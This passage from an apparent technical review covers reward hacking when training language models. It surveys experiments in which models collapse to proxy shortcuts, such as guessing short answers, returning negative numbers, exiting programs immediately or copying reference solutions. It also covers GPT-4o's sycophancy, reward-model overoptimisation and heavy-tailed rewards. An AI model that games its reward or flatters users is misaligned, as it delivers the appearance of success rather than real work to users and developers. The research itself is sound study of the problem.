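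Christiano and Greenblatt don't regard survival as success either. Christiano also wants humanity to build a flourishing civilisation, and Greenblatt expects a takeover to leave people without power and the long-run future much worse, even if nobody dies. Greenblatt therefore thinks that expecting a takeover to kill 90% of people rather than 25% shouldn't much change what anyone does now.

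## What happens when a proxy is added to the true reward in training?

Developers today often train a model on a reward close to V, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests, plus a proxy for something else they want, such as short answers. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, found that the model can then stop solving the problems altogether, a worse result than the briefer and perhaps slightly less accurate answers one might expect.

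The experiments used GRPO to train two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on hard maths problems. The true reward, V, was 1 if the final answer matched the key and 0 otherwise. Each run added one of two proxies to V, and both proxies were also worth 0 or 1. The brevity reward, which encourages something a developer might well want, went to any response under 200 tokens (word fragments). The negative-answer reward, which imitates a flaw in a grader, went to any response whose final answer was below zero, although only about 5% of the problems had negative answers.

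The table gives pass@4, the share of new problems on which at least one of four attempts was correct.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| V only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| 0.9V + 0.1P | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| P counts only if V = 1 | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

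Training on an equal sum of the true reward and a brevity reward cut the 1.7B model's average response from 479 tokens to 9. These short responses consisted of an answer template with a guessed number. When the proxy rewarded negative answers instead, 99.9% of the model's answers were negative. The combined reward rose during these runs while accuracy collapsed.

The same thing happened when the models wrote programs. The true reward, V, rewarded passing every unit test. The proxy rewarded running in under 60 milliseconds or, in a harsher version, under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program achieved. The 1.7B model's pass@4 rose from 0.176 before training to 0.325 after training on V alone. After training on the equally weighted sum of V and the proxy, it was 0.096 with the 60-millisecond proxy and zero with the 3-millisecond proxy, because nearly all the programs exited immediately.

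Stronger models failed too. Llama-3.1-8B solved 87% of an easier set of problems within four attempts before training, but 7.5% after training on the equal sum with negative answers. For most of its run, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was about as accurate as the same model trained on V alone, but it then collapsed to 4% accuracy, against 71% for V alone. A collapse can also be hard to detect when accuracy is low even with V alone. On the hard problems, a Llama model that had learned to give 8-token guesses was right 17% of the time, compared with 20% for the same model trained on V alone.

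### Why an equal sum rewards the easier objective

Li and colleagues explain the collapse with a model of a single prompt and three possible actions. One action earns nothing. The easy action always earns P, and also earns V with probability η. The hard action earns both rewards with probability η; otherwise, it earns V alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ. So η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ measures how reliably a real attempt at the task succeeds.

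Suppose η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, so real attempts rarely fail:

| Action | Average V | Average P | Equal mixture (λ = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.10 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Hard | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.505 |

The easy action has the higher score even though its V is about a ninth of the hard action's. In general, its score under the equal mixture is higher by ½(1 − η)(1 − ρ), which is positive unless real attempts always succeed or the two rewards always come together.

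They prove that GRPO, with the randomness of sampling averaged out, converges to the easy action from any starting policy. This holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives more credit for earning one than neither. The proof compares the two actions. With probability η, each action earns both rewards. Otherwise, the easy action always earns one reward, while the hard action earns one or none. A higher reward never lowers a response's GRPO score if the rest of the group stays the same, so the easy action has the higher average score under every policy. Training also reinforces the easy action more often as the model produces it more often.

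Early progress can be misleading because V can rise before it falls. In a simulation that starts with the hard action at 45% and the easy action at 5%, the hard action becomes more likely at first, but the easy action then takes over and reaches 99% after about 10,000 updates. The takeover can also be extremely slow. One simulation with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5 took a million updates, and a real training run might end long before that.

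Whether the easy action is a failure depends on what people value. If they really value brevity as much as correctness, a short guess is what they asked for. If they care more about correctness, a larger λ should help. In this model, the hard action has the higher weighted score when

λρ > 1 − λ

Any λ above 0.53 is enough when ρ = 0.9, but λ has to exceed 0.91 when ρ = 0.1, so harder problems need more weight on V.

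### How a weight of 0.1 disappears

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so the effect of the weights is not as simple as that formula implies. By the formula alone, λ = 0.9 should protect V on any prompt where real attempts succeed more than one time in nine.

Take a group of eight responses to a problem that none of them solves. One response earns the proxy reward, which has weight w in the sum, and the other seven earn nothing. The mean is w/8. The variance is w² · (1/8) · (7/8), so the standard deviation is w√7/8. The score of the rewarded response is

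(w − w/8) / (w√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The w cancels. A proxy with a weight of 0.1, or 0.001, gets the same score as a correct answer would get if it were the only success in the group. (This calculation divides by eight when averaging the squared deviations. Some implementations divide by seven, as the earlier GRPO examples did, which gives 2.47 but still removes w.)

The weight matters again once the group contains a correct answer. Suppose one response gets a reward of 0.9 for being correct, another gets 0.1 from the proxy, and six get nothing. The correct response then scores 2.63 and the proxy response scores −0.08, so training slightly discourages the shortcut.

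The effect of adding the proxy therefore depends on how often a group has no correct answer. The untrained 1.7B model got 6.8% of its attempts right. If every problem were equally hard for it, about 57% of groups of eight would have no correct answer. The true share is higher because problems vary in difficulty. In many of those groups, no response earns the proxy reward either, and the model learns nothing from them. But whenever one response does earn it, GRPO reinforces that response at full strength.

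A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but skips the division. The lone proxy response then scores 0.0875 at a weight of 0.1, while a lone correct response scores 0.7875 at a weight of 0.9, so the ratio of nine to one survives. In the three-action model, Dr. GRPO picks the hard action exactly when λρ > 1 − λ. GRPO is less predictable. At ρ = 0.3 the formula requires λ above 0.77, but GRPO needs about 0.83 even if the hard action starts at 85%. If the easy action starts at 60% and the hard one at 10%, GRPO picks the easy action at every weight tested, up to λ = 0.999. At ρ = 0.2 or below it does so from both starting points. (These simulations assume that no response can earn both rewards.)

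Li and colleagues conclude that no fixed weight is safe for a training set that includes very hard prompts. But their simulations treat each prompt separately, while a real model can apply what it learns on easier problems to harder ones. The experimental results are mixed. With negative answers on the 1.7B model, every proxy weight from 0.1 to 0.5 led to nearly 100% negative answers, and smaller weights only delayed this. On the 4B model, a weight of 0.1 did no visible harm. The 4B model's starting accuracy can't explain the difference, because it was lower than the 1.7B model's. Perhaps the 4B model learned to solve problems before it came across the shortcut often enough to learn it, but no experiment tested that.

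A KL penalty didn't help either. A weak penalty left the collapse unchanged, and one a hundred times stronger kept the models from learning much.

*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write programs for graphics processors, reports a similar effect with only one reward. When a small model couldn't write a correct program, the only responses with a positive reward were probably those that called or copied the reference solution, and normalisation reinforced them disproportionately. The remedy was to start from a more capable model. This supports the link between failure and hacking, but it doesn't show how much normalisation contributed, because normalisation stayed the same. The stronger model also hacked the reward in a subtler way, rewriting the simple operations and leaving the important ones to an existing library, until a stricter check gave such responses zero reward.

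### A bad sum or a failed search?

A collapse can mean that the shortcut has the highest weighted sum, or that training missed a policy with a higher one. Li and colleagues report both accuracy and the proxy rate for every run, which makes it possible to tell these apart. The model trained on V alone is a useful comparison. It had the same starting point and number of training steps, so the best achievable score on any mixture is at least as high as that model's score on that mixture.

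The table applies each mixture to two versions of the 1.7B model. Accuracy here is the average over single attempts.

| Proxy | λ | Model trained on the mixture | Model trained on V only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.5 | 0.560 | 0.212 |
| Brevity | 0.9 | 0.239 | 0.290 |
| Negative answers | 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.173 |
| Negative answers | 0.9 | 0.124 | 0.283 |

At equal weights, the collapsed models have much higher mixture scores than the accurate ones. To restore accuracy with negative answers, the developers would have to change the reward rather than optimise more thoroughly, because a model that always gives a negative answer earns half a point every time.

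At λ = 0.9, the models trained on the mixture have lower mixture scores than the models trained without it. The accurate model scores higher on the mixture, but training failed to find it. The collapse therefore doesn't contradict the proof that raising λ never lowers V, because the proof applies only to an optimiser that finds the best option.

For negative answers, the collapsed model and the accurate one score equally on the combined reward at a λ of about 0.77. When the proxy's weight was 0.3 or more, the collapse therefore improved the combined reward. At a weight of 0.1, the accurate model scores higher, so the collapse was a failure of training.

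Even when the two rewards have equal weights, training can miss the optimum. Llama-3.2-3B, trained with GRPO on correctness plus brevity, produced guesses of 6 to 8 tokens with an accuracy of at most 0.29. When trained with Dr. GRPO on the same sum, it produced short reasoning that fitted within the length limit and had an accuracy of at least 0.55. Nearly all responses were short in both cases, so GRPO's lower accuracy left it with a clearly lower total reward.

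### Does normalising each reward help?

If dividing the total reward by its standard deviation causes trouble, one alternative is to normalise each reward before adding them, as GDPO does. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) reports that this avoids reward hacking. Li and colleagues found that the same method collapsed like the others, with a pass@4 of 0.151 on the 1.7B model with brevity and 0.033 with negative answers.

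The two papers study different problems. Ichihara and colleagues consider rewards with unequal spreads. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of about 5.1. The GRPO score then correlates at about 0.98 with the wider reward and 0.20 with the narrower one. Normalising each reward before summing makes both correlations 0.71.

In the main experiment, models translated English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more between responses than accuracy scores did. Under ordinary GRPO, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. A separate language model judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36%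 of the time. When the two rewards were normalised separately, accuracy rose slightly to 0.66 and readability to 0.69, and the judge preferred the trained model's translations 69% of the time.

But GRPO's two scores add up to 1.50, against 1.35 with separate normalisation, and the two other models tested on this task show the same ordering, so GRPO was not failing to maximise the sum. The raw sum favoured readability at the expense of accuracy, and normalisation helped by changing that trade-off. Ichihara and colleagues' own control supports this explanation, because the hacking also disappeared when they rescaled the rewards once in advance, using fixed averages and spreads. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group.

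Li and colleagues' rewards were both 0 or 1, so they were already on the same scale. In that case, normalising each reward separately can make a rare shortcut more attractive. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, four earn only the true reward, one earns only the proxy, and three earn neither. Ordinary GRPO with equal weights gives the correct responses and the proxy response the same score, 0.77. With separate normalisation, the correct responses score 0.62 and the proxy response scores 1.65, because earning the proxy is rarer in this group than being correct.

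Separate normalisation doesn't always fail. The convergence theorem doesn't cover it, and in simulations with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, it can preserve the hard action if η is above 0.18. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is unsuitable when one objective matters more, and leave unequal weights for later work. Normalisation would not cancel weights applied after it. In the group where one response earns only the proxy and no response is correct, a proxy weight of 0.1 would reduce that response's score from 2.65 to 0.26.

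GDPO applies weights in this way, but Liu and colleagues found that the weights still had little effect over a wide range. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on maths with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness reward's weight at 1 and varied the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.25. With both GRPO and GDPO, lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a US maths competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly increased only at 0.25.

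Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn. In a smaller model's training curves, the length reward came close to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. However, even a perfect optimiser can give the same result over a range of weights if the trade-off frontier has a corner. To show that training did not respond to the weights, one would need evidence that it missed a better-scoring policy, as it did in the runs at λ = 0.9 above.

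### Giving credit for the proxy only when the answer is right

Both Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues recommend making the proxy conditional on V. In Li and colleagues' version, with V and P each 0 or 1, the reward is

V · (1 + bP) / (1 + b)

where b sets the size of the bonus. With b = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 however short it is, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. A response that earns only the proxy can never get a positive GRPO score, because no response in its group can have a lower reward. In the three-action model, training now converges to the hard action whenever ρ is above zero.

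The last row of the first table shows the results. When brevity was the proxy added to V, the 1.7B model had a pass@4 of 0.453, compared with 0.481 when trained on V alone. Its responses were 33% shorter, and the 4B model's were 44% shorter. When the proxy was negative answers, accuracy matched that of training on V alone. Varying b from 0.25 to 4 never caused a collapse.

Rewarding only answers that succeed on both the true reward and the proxy works less well than the conditional reward. On the 1.7B model, a reward of 1 for answers that are both correct and short, and 0 for all others, gave a pass@4 of only 0.142. Under that rule, a long correct solution gets the same reward as a wrong answer, while a short lucky guess gets the full reward. The conditional reward avoids this by still rewarding long correct solutions.

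Liu and colleagues' length experiment gives a less dramatic example, because 4,000 tokens leave room for real reasoning:

| AIME results | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

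Making the length reward conditional recovered accuracy but led to more long answers. Changing the reward's weight also had a steadier effect than before. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on correctness alone, so it can't show how much the length reward still reduced accuracy.

A conditional reward can still favour a much less accurate policy. Suppose long reasoning always gives the right answer and short reasoning gives it 60% of the time. With b = 1, the average reward is 0.5 for long reasoning and 0.6 for short reasoning, so the policy with the highest reward gets 40% of answers wrong. The three-action model leaves out this possibility because it has no short but less reliable way of solving the problem. The Llama models did have that option, and their accuracy was 0.66 and 0.63 under the conditional brevity reward, compared with 0.77 for both when trained on V alone.

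The method also requires knowing which reward should come first. Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each reward alone and giving priority to the one that moves the model least, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that shortcuts tend to be responses the original model almost never gives. In every setting they tried, this test picked correctness, and the proxies moved the models 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did. But a useless reward the model already earns most of the time would also move it little, and they acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee agreement with the true objective. If the correctness check is faulty, a conditional reward will also reinforce the wrong answers that pass it.

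### GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1

Companies also combine rewards when training the models they release, and two have described cases where this went wrong. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

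OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

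Adding a reward can reduce the main reward's influence even if the main reward's own weight stays the same. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and developers add another with a weight of 0.25, the main reward's share of the total weight falls from 100% to 80%. However, OpenAI didn't give the actual weights, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent information, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The thumbs reward is a plausible contributor, but without a comparison to a version of the update that lacked only that reward, we can't tell how much of the change it caused.

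The pre-release tests had a related weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and judged its success partly by the same thumbs ratings. Those results looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that lasted 1,700 steps and used a proxy, rewards from learned models of human preferences, only in the last 400. DeepSeek limited these rewards because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Fixed rules scored the reasoning problems and the preference models scored general requests, so the mixture mostly used different scorers for different prompts.

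The evidence is a graph from a run with the helpfulness reward model. The reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. This ties the decline to a particular reward more closely than OpenAI's account does. DeepSeek attributes the decline to the model learning to exploit biases in the reward model. But the graph doesn't include a matching run without that reward, and programming skill might also decline because the model was training on other kinds of requests. The graph also doesn't show that 400 steps is the right limit.

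The journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), compares the model before and after the whole final stage. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of how well a model answers general requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Its AIME accuracy rose from 78.1% to 79.8%, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. The stage as a whole therefore improved performance on both kinds of task, but gains in the first 1,300 steps could hide losses in the last 400. The Arena-Hard score also isn't fully independent of the training reward, because DeepSeek built the helpfulness reward model from comparisons that used Arena-Hard's prompt format.

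DeepSeek's best-controlled test used a different proxy. Its models tended to mix languages while reasoning, so the company added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. The model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on, while the one trained with it kept to one language, did about as well at maths and did slightly worse at coding. Adding this proxy directly to the reward caused no collapse, probably because a correct solution can nearly always be written in a single language. In the three-action model, that corresponds to η close to 1.

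## How does true value move when training follows a learned reward model?

Answer keys and unit tests cover only some of what people ask of language models. For an essay or a piece of advice, developers usually collect human judgements, fit a reward model to them and train the language model on the reward model's score. That score is then P, and V has no weight in the reward.

### From comparisons to a score

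A labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert describes the standard way to turn such choices into scores, the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each response a hidden strength and assumes that a response wins with probability equal to its share of the pair's combined strength. Writing each strength as e^P gives

Pr(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(P₁ − P₂))

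A one-point lead gives a response a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as likely as possible, by minimising the average of −log(probability of the choice made). The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below.

The comparisons constrain P only on responses similar to those people compared. On other responses, the score is an extrapolation, and optimisation tends to produce such responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that optimising against a reward model at first produced summaries that people preferred, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

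### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Measuring that curve precisely with human judges would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score served as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

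They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, so n = 1,000 gives about 5.9 nats, the unit of KL when logarithms are natural. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

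best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises and b sets how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

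Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that they chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain. It can't hold near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, but that a quadratic in d fits about as well.

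Larger reward models delayed the fall in true value. In reinforcement learning, a was about the same for reward models of every size, while b shrank smoothly as they grew. If a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. More data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference.

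A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one because it started out better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods.

Gao and colleagues link the two constants to two kinds of error. Selecting for noise slows the rise in true value, as in the earlier model of value plus independent normal error, but can't make true value fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses moving outside the range on which the reward model was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better.

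This suggests collecting new comparisons during training. If developers cover the same distance in k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each one, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts a gain of b · d · log k over a single round. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which the experiments did not test.

### What a gold reward can stand for

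A gold model can label as many pairs as researchers need and score every response in every run. It is a reasonable stand-in for V for measuring how far a learned proxy departs from whatever produced its labels.

The gold model can't show how far human labels are from what people actually want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A gold model that reproduced that feedback would score this as a success.

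The gold model and the proxy may also share mistakes, especially if they come from the same family, as they did here. Exploiting those mistakes raises both scores, so the gold reward could still be rising when real value has started to fall. A gold model can also be hacked like any other reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues, who used a similar arrangement, left out a comparison run trained on the gold reward because enough optimisation could exploit that reward. The study of summaries shows that real human preference for a model's outputs can also rise and then fall, but it doesn't show that the peak comes at the same point as in a synthetic experiment.

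### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in V grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

In their model, the V of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a response usable with probability p. The starting policy doesn't favour good responses. They prove that

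gain in V ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

A KL budget of K is roughly enough to pick the best of e^K candidates. The earlier best-of-N rule then gives a gain of about σ√(2K).

The limit from the data has a similar explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and contain no information about any others, so the expected V of any other response is the average. Even with an unlimited budget, a policy can't expect to do better than the best of the roughly 2pM usable responses in the data.

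A policy can get within a factor of about √2 of this limit when M and K are large. Comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses gives their full ranking, and the policy then chooses from the top. This also works with noisy labels, because ranking the responses by their share of wins gives nearly the right order.

More data therefore helps only a little. If every response is usable, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a gain of 37% from 500 times as much data. The useful KL budget grows with log M, so doubling the data raises it by only about 0.7 nats.

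To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. They recorded each proxy's highest average gold reward across all values of N. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

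But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The square root did significantly better only for the two larger proxies. So the experiment is strong evidence that returns to data diminish about as fast as a logarithm, and weaker evidence for the exact formula. The experiment added data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so it doesn't show the effect of more comparisons per prompt. It also didn't train any policies, but selected or reweighted responses written by a fixed model.

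In the theory, V levels off and never falls. The proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected V given the comparisons. Average P then equals average V for any policy that relies on those comparisons, so extra optimisation neither raises nor lowers V. A fall like the one Gao and colleagues measured requires a proxy that scores some responses higher than the comparisons justify. The experiment's fit covers only the height of each peak, so it doesn't settle how V moves after the peak.

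### The KL penalty as a second kind of mixture

According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a KL penalty is the most common way to prevent reward hacking with proxy rewards. Training then maximises

average P − β · KL(π, π₀)

where π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the starting policy and β is the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses y that π produces. Splitting that logarithm in two shows that the objective is a sum of three things: the proxy score P(y), β times log π₀(y), and β times the entropy of π, which measures how varied its responses are. The penalty therefore mixes P with a preference for responses the starting model was already likely to give. V still has no weight.

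*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best policy for this objective. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(P(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives P(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

π* is the best policy because Z doesn't depend on π and the KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two policies are identical.

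*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and e^(P/β) as the evidence. Whether the result is good then depends on both.

The four options used earlier show how this works. Their values of (V, P) are (10, 0) for A, (0, 10) for B, (7, 7) for C and (0, 0) for D. The starting policy again picks C and D 45% of the time each, and A and B 5% each.

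| Penalty strength β | Chance of B | Chance of C | KL | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 5% | 45% | 0 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 14% | 68% | 0.23 | 4.93 |
| 3 | 21% | 71% | 0.49 | 5.04 |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 1.69 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 2.84 | 0.15 |

As the penalty weakens, V rises and then falls. At first the policy mainly moves from D to C, which is better on both measures. Later it moves from C to B, which the starting policy rarely chose.

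Swapping the starting chances of B and C makes B common and C rare. Average V then starts at 0.85 and drops to 0.30 at β = 3. The penalty and the options are the same as before, but the penalty now preserves bad tendencies.

In this example, the best β depends on V, which developers can't observe directly. Gao and colleagues also found that a penalty didn't improve the trade-off between gold reward and KL. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

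### When the starting model's habits are a good guide

Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee, described earlier, applies when P correlates positively with V under the starting policy. In the example, the first starting policy meets this condition, but the second doesn't because its correlation is negative. The condition is plausible for a chatbot because the reward model usually learns from comparisons of the starting model's responses.

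They tested penalties in five environments, training on a proxy and measuring a separate true reward. Three of them show the main pattern:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Blood glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
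| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | Not run |

For the chatbot, the usual KL penalty prevented a loss of about 7.2 points and added a gain of about 0.4. In the blood glucose task, it prevented a severe loss but didn't improve on the starting policy. The proxy reward there is higher when less is spent on insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, so each action stays close to the starting policy's, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in occupancy, meaning how often the policy reaches each situation, addresses this directly. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

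These results use the best of several penalty strengths, judged by the true reward. Developers without access to V would have to choose the strength some other way.

The correlation alone also promises little. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation r. With P scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the starting policy, the gain in V, in its own standard deviations, is at least

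r · (average P) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (average P)²)

In the first version of the example, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.084 from always choosing C, which is only slightly more than the 0.080 from the earlier bound and still far below the actual gain. Because the formula gives the exact worst case, a stronger guarantee requires knowing more about V than its correlation with P. The correlation places no limit on how bad V could be for options that the starting policy never chose.

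### When a small divergence hides a very large score

A KL penalty can fail even if the policy stays very close to where it started. Kwa and colleagues prove that if P is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average P and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

Suppose the chance that a response from the original policy scores above t on P is 1/t³. A new policy could give responses that score above 1,000 a total probability of 1%, and otherwise behave as before. This adds about 10 points or more to average P, with a KL divergence from the original policy of about 0.15 nats. Giving a probability of one in 100,000 to responses that score above a million adds at least as much to average P, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Higher-scoring responses are rarer, so each unit of probability given to them adds more divergence, but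 the probability needed for the same gain falls faster than the divergence per unit grows. If the chance of scoring above t were e^−t instead, each change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

The new policy still behaves like the old one at least 99% of the time, so its average V hardly changes unless V has extreme values too. The formula for π* also gives no valid policy in this case, because the average of e^(P/β) is infinite, so no Z can make the probabilities add up to 1.

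Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training must find such a policy, since that depends on how training proceeds. The reward models they examined also looked light-tailed. Scores for 16,000 ordinary responses were approximately normally distributed. They searched for adversarial text and found one response with a high score, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02.

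That doesn't explain why V fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because a light-tailed error that is independent of V should let V keep rising as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the error and V are not independent, since responses that exploit the proxy's errors tend to have features that lower V. A KL penalty limits how far the policy can shift toward such responses, but it doesn't remove the dependence.

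In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created heavy tails by raising the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but makes extreme scores enormous. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which more strongly discourages making rare responses much more likely, the gold reward typically rose and levelled off. Some of that stability may simply reflect a stronger penalty, since they kept β at 1 and the Rényi divergences they used are never smaller than KL.

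A newer attack searches directly for token sequences and finds nonsense text with abnormally high reward-model scores. A reward model can therefore look safer on ordinary samples than it is under a determined search.

Developers can rule out heavy tails by putting an upper and lower limit on the reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that this creates a new proxy error when the true objective is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fell below the lower limit.

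## What happens when the checker is right only part of the time?

An automatic verifier's reward is bounded because it is either 1 or 0, but it can still be wrong. An answer checker may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2", and unit tests may accept a program that fails on inputs they don't cover. The verdict is then a proxy, P, while V is whether the response is correct.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models acting as judges tend to accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Whether these errors slow training or ruin it depends largely on whether they are random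 or follow a pattern the model can learn.

### Random errors and the sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed random errors under GRPO. They found that the direction of learning depends on one number:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

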